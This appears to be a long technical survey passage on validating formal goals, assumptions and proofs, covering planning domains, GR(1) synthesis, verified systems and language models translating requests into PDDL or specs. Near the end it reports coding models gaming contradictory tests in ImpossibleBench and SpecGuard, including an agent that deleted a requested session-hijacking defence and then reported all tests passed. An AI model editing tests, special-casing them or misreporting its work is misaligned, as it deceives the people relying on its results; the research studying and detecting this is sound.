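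The study in *PerceptTwin* comes closer to that task. Participants watched either a video of the scene or a simulation of the robot carrying out its plan, and predicted whether the plan would succeed. Some plans failed because the robot couldn't carry out a step, which a validator can detect. Others ran to the end but could leave the world in the wrong state, which a person has to catch. A direct test of goal review would remove a condition from the goal, show people the resulting plan, and count how many noticed. There seems to be no published study of that kind for planning goals.

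Long plans will probably make mismatches harder to notice, so it may be better to show reviewers what a plan changes. Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the set of facts that differ between the final state the user expected and the one the robot reaches. In the kitchen example, this set contains one fact, *shirt-clean*. A reviewer who hasn't written down an expected state can compare the final state with the starting one. In the tests by Klassen and colleagues, ordinary plans changed between 5 and 17 facts that weren't in the goal, which is a short enough list to read. The list omits anything the robot changes and then restores, unless the designer adds facts that record what happened along the way.

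### Facts that have no symbol

All of these checks depend on the domain file. If its author had never included *shirt-clean* and had described the first action as "wipe with cloth", the shirt plan would have no recorded side effects, and its final state would match the one the user expected. The robot would have no reason to ask about the shirt, and no explanation would mention it.

Klassen and colleagues note that experts usually design planning domains by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue that every practical model is incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

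Learning a domain from data may produce a much larger vocabulary. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) suggest that users may then write incomplete goals more often, because plans can change the world in more ways, but that planners may also recognise side effects users hadn't thought of.

Until then, pictures may help users notice what the symbols leave out. Someone who watches a simulation of the robot wiping the floor may recognise the shirt even if the planner has no symbol for it, but only if the simulation's builder included the shirt.

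## Checking the assumptions and the unverified parts around a proof

A proof that a system meets its goal depends on assumptions, as a plan depends on its domain file. If an assumption is false, the system can fail even though the proof contains no mistake, and sometimes the system itself makes the assumption false.

### Complying by breaking an assumption

Reactive synthesis automatically builds a controller from a formula of the form "A implies G", where A is the set of assumptions about the environment and G is what the controller must guarantee.

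| A | G | "A implies G" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Only one of the four cases makes the formula false, so a controller can comply by making G true or by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

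They also give a small formal example in which the environment sends requests and the controller must grant each one at the next step. Assumption A is that the environment keeps sending requests forever but never repeats one before a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the environment can't meet both conditions after its first request, so A is false and the controller has complied by doing nothing. Here the controller causes the vacuous pass, whereas the rule about the lift button held vacuously because nobody happened to press the button.

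*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a real tool doing this. Its example is a six-cell maze that a robot shares with a moving obstacle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | robot's goal | free | obstacle's goal |
| **Bottom** | obstacle's goal and start | free | robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the top and bottom cells on the left and right, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only through the middle. The robot must keep visiting each of its two goals forever. No controller could guarantee this if the obstacle could stay in the middle forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting both of its own goals, so it must repeatedly leave the middle free.

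The sensible strategy is for the robot to wait until the obstacle has passed through the middle, then go through itself. But when the researchers gave the problem to slugs, a synthesis tool, it returned a controller that drives the robot to the bottom left cell once the obstacle has moved to the top row, and keeps it there. The obstacle can then never visit that goal again, which makes the assumption false. The robot therefore satisfies the specification even though it never visits either of its own goals again. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce controllers like this.

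### A repair and what it costs

The repair adds a requirement that the controller be non-conflicting. At every point in every run, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that makes the assumptions about repeated events true. The obstacle doesn't have to continue that way, but the robot must not prevent it from doing so.

A designer can't get the same effect by adding another temporal formula to the goal, because each formula is true or false of a single run. Suppose the obstacle never returns to the bottom left. The robot is at fault if it would have blocked every attempt, but not if the obstacle could have returned and didn't. The recorded run could be the same in both cases, because the difference is in what the robot would have done if the obstacle had moved differently. The designer's wish was reasonable, but the goal language couldn't express it, so the researchers had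 to change the algorithm instead.

Their method applies to GR(1), a widely used format for stating assumptions and guarantees about what must always hold and what must keep happening. For both the usual GR(1) algorithm and the new one, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of states, but the new algorithm was about ten times slower on the mazes.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual method: time | States in controller | Non-conflicting method: time | States in controller |
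|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | under 1 s | 34 | 8 s | 1,401 |
| 3 × 20 | 21 s | 64 | 201 s | 5,799 |
| 63 × 2 | under 1 s | 397 | 32 s | 14,259 |

The usual method's controllers are smaller because they all block the obstacle, which is easier than sharing the maze with it. When the researchers let the obstacle jump over the robot, blocking no longer worked, and the usual method's controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926. A surprisingly small controller may therefore be a warning sign, though nobody seems to have tested controller size as a check.

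The repair also assumes the environment is as flexible as the model allows. In the sensible strategy, the robot waits in the bottom middle cell while the obstacle heads for the top right. The robot is in the way if the obstacle first has to return to the bottom left to recharge its battery, a requirement that isn't in the model.

### Assumptions that fail on their own

Even a controller that never interferes with its assumptions may behave badly once one of them fails. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption is false and the formula allows the system to stop serving planes altogether. Most people would want it to respond a little more slowly, or to turn away only the extra planes.

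They suggest that a controller should deliver G whenever A holds, deliver as much of G as it can when A fails, keep trying to deliver G even when it would fail in the worst case, and help the environment keep A true. Standard synthesis ensures only the first of these aims, and none of the 11 approaches they compare achieves all four. The table shows some of the alternatives.

| Approach | What it changes | What it leaves open |
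|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | The controller must obey rules about single steps until the environment breaks one | The controller can still withhold anything it only has to do "eventually" |
| Robust synthesis | A small violation of A may cause only a small violation of G | The controller prepares for the worst case, so it may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
| Best-effort strategies | When the controller can't guarantee G, it still makes moves that might succeed | The controller may still break A |
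| Handing over to a person | The controller warns an operator before it might fail | Someone has to be available |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Each of two programs must work with any partner that meets the partner's specification | There may be no solution, even when a particular pair of programs would work together |

Reviewers can also use a simple test that Bloem and colleagues take from earlier work. Reviewers swap the two players and use a realisability checker to test whether the environment can keep A true whatever the controller does. If it can, no controller can comply by breaking A. The maze fails this test because the robot can block the obstacle. A specification that fails needs a closer look, but the failure doesn't prove that the controller will comply by breaking A, since the maze also has a sensible solution.

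Designers may also choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, whether or not they are true. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn about this in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, and use an arbiter much like the one discussed earlier under realisability. The arbiter controls a shared channel that a third party can lock, but its specification originally assumed that nobody ever locks it.

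Suppose somebody then locks the channel. An earlier repair tool responded by deleting both the false assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked channel, so the repaired controller could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues discuss two alternatives that keep all the guarantees. One is the repair suggested for the earlier arbiter, which is to assume that the lock always comes off eventually. The arbiter can't make this assumption false because it doesn't control the lock.

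The other assumes that the channel is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. But "if granted, then unlocked" is logically equivalent to "if locked, then not granted", which is the rule the arbiter is supposed to obey. Suppose a request is waiting, the third party locks the channel permanently, and the environment moves first at each step, as in the maze. An arbiter that respects the lock never serves the request, so it breaks a guarantee while the assumption is true. An arbiter that grants access anyway breaks the rule about the lock, but it also makes the assumption false, so it still satisfies the specification. The repaired specification still lists every guarantee, but only an arbiter that will grant access despite the lock can satisfy it.

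Tools can also propose assumptions. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) describes a method that starts from a strategy by which the environment could defeat every controller. The method finds simple assumptions that would rule out that strategy, adds one, and repeats until the specification is realisable or the search reaches its limit. In one example, the environment wins by keeping a request signal on forever, so the method generates the assumption that the signal will always switch off again.

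The tool discards any assumption that contradicts the existing ones, since contradictory assumptions would make every specification trivially realisable. It can't check whether a consistent assumption is true. Alur and colleagues keep the formulas simple so that the user can judge them, which requires examining whatever sends the requests.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Engineers who verify software make similar assumptions about networks, disks and the tools that run the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for mistakes in three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three store copies of data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when messages go missing. IronFleet and Verdi must also keep them consistent when machines crash.

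The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 faults. They read the code and its documentation, wrote tests, and used a fuzzer, a program that subjects a system to unusual events such as duplicate messages and incomplete writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also checked for bugs that people had reported in unverified systems.

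| System | In the specification | In the verification tools | At the interface with unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the faults, 11 in all, were in code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. Often it doesn't, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one.

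One Verdi fault was in code that the tool had generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use. It assumed that there would be enough memory, and the verified program itself made that assumption false.

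IronFleet recognises duplicate requests and carries out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug because they didn't take the standard property they had proved to include handling duplicates. Someone who built a payment service on IronFleet could easily have understood the property differently.

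The faults in the verification tools are the most alarming. IronFleet's package contained incompatible files that made the prover crash. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed the one about the crash. It therefore reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false, and went on to build them. A reviewer can guard against this in a few minutes by checking that the tool rejects an obviously wrong program.

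Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. They found 12 such errors in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no errors in the verified systems' protocols is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

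The 16 faults were also concentrated in the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The researchers built tests for only these parts, not the verified code, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 faults.

Many products have less protection than these three, because developers often verify the design of a protocol and then write the program by hand. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that such a program is only as solid as its developers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Verdi, which also implements Raft, had eight faults even with a proof about the code itself.

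### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct output in advance. Fonseca and colleagues report that these tests covered 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

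*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports that the errors found in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered. After about six years of processor time, a later version was the only compiler tested that had not been found to produce wrong code. One of the earlier errors was in CompCert's model of one type of processor, which allowed numbers too large for the instruction that had to hold them. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such numbers. It did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

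CompCert probably did better than the distributed systems partly because it runs in a simpler environment. A compiler reads one file and writes another, so it doesn't have to handle lost messages or a crash halfway through saving a snapshot. Its goal is also easier to state, since the translated program should do what the original does.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Verified systems used to be rare because proofs took so much work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

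The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. Claude's task was to go beyond testing many inputs and prove that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 test programs, the proof shows the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

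This is an impressive result, and the goal is unusually hard to get wrong because it comes from tests that developers already used. But the goal is also weak, because an image library that returned a black picture for every file could satisfy it. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the test programs call, and only when a program does one thing at a time. In a separate part of the project, according to OpenNET, Claude proved a much stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

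The proofs are about compiled code, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine them. They do rely on models of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. Someone who compiles the same library for an ordinary server, which probably has an x86 processor, will run a different program that the proofs don't cover. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a first proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

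A label such as "formally verified" would be more useful if it included the property proved, the inputs covered, the exact program and the models behind the proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use the phrase for many different things.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

A processor follows written instructions because people designed it to, but most of the world doesn't work that way. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith explained why this limits what a proof can establish. A proof of correctness connects a program to a specification. Both are descriptions based on a model, which includes some features of the world and leaves out the rest. When the program runs, it acts on the world, not on the model. A proof can't establish that the model fits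 the world, because the world isn't a formal object that a proof could refer to.

In Smith's example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had detected the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when deciding how the system should behave, so a proof that the system met its specification would not have helped.

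Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to extend proofs to AI systems that act in the world. The 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model corresponds to A, and the safety specification to G.

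In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can model the physical world well enough. This objection is more serious for some specifications than for others. For a machine that makes DNA to order, a proof that it refuses every sequence on a fixed list of dangerous ones would mostly be about software. A proof that it never makes anything harmful would need a model of what every possible sequence does in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to that.

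Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model. The model can include uncertainty, and the certificate can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This works well when the modellers know what they are unsure about, such as the friction of a floor, but it doesn't help with something they never considered. A model that left out the moon would have given a very low probability of a false alarm, and the proof of that figure could still have been correct.

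An AI system could also make the world model false, as the robot did when it blocked the obstacle. A model of how customers respond to prices may stop being accurate once an AI system starts setting the prices. And if a planner searches millions of plans for one that the model rates as safe and effective, it is likely to find plans that are rated highly because of a mistake in the model. This can happen without any intent, because choosing the highest-rated plan favours mistakes that make a plan look good.

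A proof can be valuable even if, as *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues, it only moves the problem to the model. The faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were in a few hundred lines of code that testers could concentrate on, and none were in the parts with proofs. This worked because the developers could describe nearly everything else precisely. It would work less well for a world model, because most of the model is uncertain.

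Events in 2026 have settled part of this debate. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs much less work to write, and pointed out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense because a small checker will reject a bad proof. The work on the 123 libraries largely confirms this, so the effort of writing proofs is no longer a good argument against guaranteed safe AI. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, say the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They describe an engineer who had an AI model describe some software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the software is correct, because the proofs are about the description and not the software itself.

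None of this answers Dickson's objection. The recent successes are all in software, where the model describes a machine that people built to match it. Such guarantees are realistic for the software around an AI system, such as the program that limits which files the system can open. For a goal like "cause no serious harm", the certificate would be only as reliable as its world model, and nobody knows how to build that model.

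### What a reviewer should list

Before relying on a proof, a reviewer should write down every assumption and, for each one, who or what could make it false, including whether the system itself could. The table lists these for a warehouse robot whose goal is to deliver every order eventually.

| Assumption | What could make it false | Could the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked aisle eventually clears | A pallet that nobody moves | Yes, by standing in the way of the person who would move it |
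| The battery lasts until the next charge | An old battery | Yes, by taking long routes |
| Every message from the server arrives once | A network fault | Yes, by sending so many messages that the network drops some |
| No more than 40 orders arrive in an hour | A sale | No |
| *Delivered* is true only when the parcel has arrived | A faulty sensor | Possibly, depending on how the sensor works |

When the robot could break an assumption, the reviewer can run the test with the players swapped, or ask for a non-conflicting controller. Turning the assumption into a guarantee is often simpler. For example, the specification can require the robot to return to the charger while it still has enough power to get there, instead of assuming that the battery will last. This requires a model of how fast the battery drains, which engineers can measure.

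When only something other than the robot could break an assumption, somebody has to decide what the robot should do if that happens. The warehouse might want it to slow down when there are too many orders, or to stop and call for help. The robot also needs a way to detect that the assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues point out that a program monitoring the robot can never report the failure of an assumption that something will "eventually" happen, because it might still happen. An assumption that a blocked aisle clears within ten minutes is more useful, because the robot can detect when it has failed.

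The list will miss assumptions that nobody thought of. Bug reports from similar systems are a good place to find more, even if those systems have no proofs, and Fonseca and colleagues used them this way. Deliberately repeating messages, filling the disk and cutting the power halfway through a task will probably reveal a few more.

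## Checking a language model's translation of a request into a formal goal

Few people can write PDDL, so developers often have a language model write it. The user describes the task in English. The model takes this description and the domain file, and writes a problem file containing the starting state and the goal. A planner then looks for a plan, and a validator such as VAL checks it.

This arrangement became popular because early language models translated better than they planned. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a goal that would "set a table for two", and the goal it wrote included suitable cups, plates and utensils. But it often failed on requests that involved counting, such as putting a pen into the box that has three books.

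All three programs can succeed on the wrong problem. Suppose a user wants a van to take a vaccine from a depot to a clinic.

| The request | The problem file |
|---|---|
| The vaccine and the van are at the depot | Both are at the depot |
| The bridge is closed, but the ring road is open | The bridge and the ring road both connect the depot to the clinic |
| Take the vaccine to the clinic | Goal: the vaccine is at the clinic |
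| Bring the van back afterwards | Nothing |

The model has written valid PDDL. The planner returns the shortest plan, which takes the vaccine over the closed bridge and leaves the van at the clinic. VAL accepts the plan because it checks each step against the same file. A reviewer who read only the goal might notice the missing return trip but could not notice the bridge error, which is in the starting state.

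### How Planetarium compares two problems

One way to measure such errors is to compare the model's file with one known to be right. Comparing the text doesn't work, because two correct files may use different names or list different facts. Zuo and colleagues therefore built a program that decides whether two files describe the same problem:

1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Labelled lines connect each fact to its objects in order, so On(A, B) differs from On(B, A).
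2. It completes each goal by adding every fact that must be true in all the goal states the planner could reach.
3. It looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that the starting states match and the completed goals match too.

With three blocks, the goal "A on B and B on C" can be met in only one way, with C on the table, nothing on A and the robot's arm empty. A file that lists all five facts is therefore equivalent to one that lists only the first two. The goal "A on B" allows C to be in more than one place, so the program would correctly distinguish it from a goal that also requires C to be alone on the table.

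The program normally has to use the same pairing for the start and the goal. Suppose both files start with A on B and C beside them, but the goal is B on C in one file and C on B in the other. Each goal just puts one block on another, so the files would look the same if the program used separate pairings. For a request like "make a tower of three blocks", where any order will do, the program compares the starts and the goals separately.

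In 2024, 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote were solvable but only 24.8% were correct, so anyone who approved every solvable problem would have been wrong almost three times in four. But many of the errors came from undefined types rather than wrong goals. The models often gave objects types, such as "block", that the domain file didn't define. A program can catch this mistake without knowing what the user wanted, and accuracy rose a good deal when the researchers ignored it.

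Planetarium can't check the translation of a real request, because nobody has a correct file to compare it with yet. It also covers only three domains, because the researchers had to work out by hand how to complete the goals in each one.

### What the checks accepted in 2026

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested checks that work without the correct file. Their system accepts a problem file only if it is valid PDDL, fits the domain file, has a plan that passes VAL, and passes a language model critic that compares it with the request. If a file fails, the model that wrote it gets a list of the faults and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers then compared the final files with reference files that the system had not been given.

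The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, and the appendix repeats them with newer ones. The table shows results for prompts with one worked example. In the temporal and numeric problems, actions take time or use up quantities such as energy, and the file must also state what to minimise.

| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: matched the reference | Temporal and numeric: accepted | Temporal and numeric: matched the reference |
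|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

The newer models have nearly solved these Planetarium problems, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence about current systems. The temporal and numeric results look much worse, but they were scored more strictly. No equivalence test exists for those domains, so a file must contain exactly the same objects, facts and objective as the reference, apart from names. A file that fails this comparison may still be equivalent to the reference. When Opus 4.7 had no worked example, all its final Planetarium files were equivalent to the references, but only 76.7% matched them exactly.

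Some of the mismatches are real errors, though. One request was for a planetary rover to take a soil sample while recharging as few times as possible. The critic accepted a file from the model that required the sample but left out the requirement to minimize recharging, so a plan with ten unnecessary recharging stops would have passed.

The critic was unreliable. The researchers judged 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini files by hand, and the critic agreed with them on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one case it objected that a crate couldn't be "clear" while resting on another crate, but in that domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate. With the newer models, the critic accepted at least 96% of the final files in every setting. That is reassuring where the files were right, but nobody audited those critics, and their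 approval of the temporal and numeric files is weak evidence of how many were right.

The high scores also depend on unusually complete requests. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* that standard test descriptions often correspond line by line to the PDDL. Many of the requests that Rosa and colleagues used came from templates that turn each fact in the reference file into English, so those requests leave out none of the facts.

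Requests written by people are a better test. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had employees of their company, most of them new to PDDL, write goals for planning problems that included video games. The models had to translate only the goal, because a game can supply its own starting state. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the right answer was to say so, but each model wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of those 45. Such a goal is especially hard to catch by running the planner, because the planner may well find a plan for it.

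### Repair that makes a goal solvable

When a planner finds no plan, a common response is to send its error message back to the language model and ask for a correction. The message shows that the goal can't be reached, but not what the user wanted. The model can clear the error by fixing the mistake, by weakening the goal, or by changing the description of the world.

Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, give an unusually clear example of the risk. When a goal contains a fact that no action can bring about, their program suggests removing the fact if it isn't necessary, adding it to the effects of an existing action, or creating a new action. Suppose a user wants a shed closed and locked, and the model forgot to include an action for locking it. Each suggestion would make the goal solvable:

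- If the model removes *locked* from the goal, the robot leaves the shed unlocked.
- If it adds *locked* to the effects of *close*, the robot also leaves the shed unlocked, but the plan says otherwise.
- If it creates a *lock* action, the plan is right, provided that the robot can actually turn a key.

Smirnov and colleagues don't claim that their checks establish the meaning of the result, and they expect a person to look at it last.

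The same thing can happen with a starting state. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem that has no plan because the model left out a road between two places. The model adds the road in response to the planner's report, which is right if the request mentioned one. But if the road is closed and the model's mistake was to put the truck on the wrong side of it, adding the road will also produce a plan. The repair loop stops as soon as there is a plan, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

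Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In one set of domains, covering depots, deliveries and satellites, the repairs that Rosa and colleagues tested raised acceptance from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered exact matches with the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. Some of the lost matches may have been harmless rewrites. Still, a repair isn't worth making if it gets one more file in 60 accepted but moves six away from a correct answer.

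The instructions probably contribute. Rosa and colleagues tell the model to return a problem that is both faithful to the request and solvable, which it can't do if the request is impossible. Balyo and colleagues saw far fewer unwanted goals after they changed their prompt to list reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. A repair loop also needs to let the model report that a request is impossible, so that the user learns that the shed has no lock.

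### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Programmers often give a coding model a description of what they want and tests that the finished program must pass. The tests then serve as the explicit goal, and they may contradict the description. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such contradictions in *ImpossibleBench*. For example, they changed a test to require the wrong number. They told the models to follow the description and report faulty tests. A model could pass only by violating the description, for instance by editing the test or writing a special case for it.

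GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, but only 2.9% when they were short programming puzzles. On SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a person. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, cheats on 81% of such tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deleted a defence against session hijacking that the task had explicitly asked for, then reported that all the tests passed.

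SpecGuard checks for the contradiction between the description and the tests before any agent starts work. One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program for the intended behaviour. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector, which runs the Lean program on each test's input and compares the result with the test's expected output. Lean then confirms by calculation that at least one test fails.

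For example, according to a bug report for the web framework Django, years should have four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001. An altered test passes only if the output is 001. The specification pads the year with zeros to four digits, so when the connector runs it on 1, the result is 0001, which doesn't match the test. Any program that meets the specification therefore fails that test, and Lean's proof of this is the certificate.

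Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with planted conflicts, and on the unaltered versions to count false alarms. They compared it with a model judge that read the description, code and tests and gave the majority verdict of five attempts.

| | SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 72.8% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
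| Conflicts certified by Lean | 49.6% | 51.1% | none |
| Conflicts declared absent | 6.6% | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict | 20.6% | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly declared 8.1% of conflicting tasks sound, compared with 39.8% for the judge. With the same model, however, the judge detected slightly more conflicts. SpecGuard made this error less often because it usually gives no verdict when it fails to find a conflict, while the judge always declares the task sound. This helps only if somebody acts on the missing verdicts. Holding back tasks with no verdict, along with those flagged as conflicting, would stop about 92% of the conflicts but also about 24% of the sound tasks.

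Having no verdict is sometimes the right result. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, one description was about stacking empty matrices, but the altered test was about multiplying them, so no faithful specification of the description could determine whether the test was correct.

A certificate is reliable only if the translation behind it is faithful. One experienced Lean user examined 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were judged faithful, with a few low marks on individual points, while Sol had two spurious ones and Kimi K3 had four. In one spurious certificate, the connector returned "fails" regardless of what the test required. The task did contain a conflict, but the same certificate would have passed for any test, so the proof was vacuous,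 much like those in the collections of mathematics problems.

Biyani and Dvijotham also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. The connector caused 69% of them, the specification 20% and the translated tests 8%. None came from Lean's proof checking. Reviewers of such a certificate should therefore start with the connector, which is often only a few lines long.

Planted conflicts may be easier to find than real ones. The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard found nine of them (41%) and certified eight of those nine. It wrongly cleared one conflict and gave no verdict on the other 12. The detection rate is modest, but each certificate gives the programmer a specific input to examine before an agent has changed anything.

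SpecGuard treats the description as correct. If the user forgot to ask for something and the tests don't cover it either, there is no contradiction to find.

### Translating the request a second time

Most requests come without tests, but a model can translate the same request several times and compare the results. Taking the most common translation is risky because models tend to repeat the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that must return the last position at which a list's value drops, or −1 if it never drops. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct. Eight shared an error that let the function return −1 even when there was a drop, so taking the most common translation would have meant choosing a wrong one.

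For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is 1, counting positions from 0. The popular specification accepts both 1 and the incorrect answer −1, so testing it with only the correct answer wouldn't expose the flaw.

Dai and colleagues make the two translations less alike. Their program cuts a set of draft specifications into fragments and builds two small formal languages from the fragments. Both languages can express all the drafts, but their formulas are structured differently, so the model can't reuse the shape of its first translation in the second. The program accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two translations are equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, the method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming problems and 42.9% on another.

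That is an improvement, particularly on the harder set, and it doesn't need a person. But both translations start from the same words, so two faithful translations of "Put A on B" will agree whatever the user wanted done with C, which the request doesn't mention.

### Translating the goal back into plain language

Another check is to translate the formal goal back into English. In the version described in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model then translates that English into a second formula, and a program compares the two. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. In the vaccine delivery, for example, the first goal leaves out the van's return, so the English description does too, and the second formula matches the first exactly despite the omission.

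Comparing the English description with the original request would expose the omission. In claimcheck, one model describes the formal statement without seeing the request, and a second model compares that description with the request. Amster and colleagues keep the request from the first model because reading "sort a list" would bias its description toward sorting. When they showed it the request, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

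Claimcheck was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Its average accuracy across faithful and unfaithful pairs, with the two kinds weighted equally, was between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model shown both the request and the formula scored between 83.0% and 88.9%, even with the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors to consult. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the Lean statements, claimcheck caught fewer of the errors, 88.4% compared with 95.9% for the single model. In a variant where the second model also saw the formula, the benefit almost disappeared with the strongest model, so this remedy may matter less as models improve.

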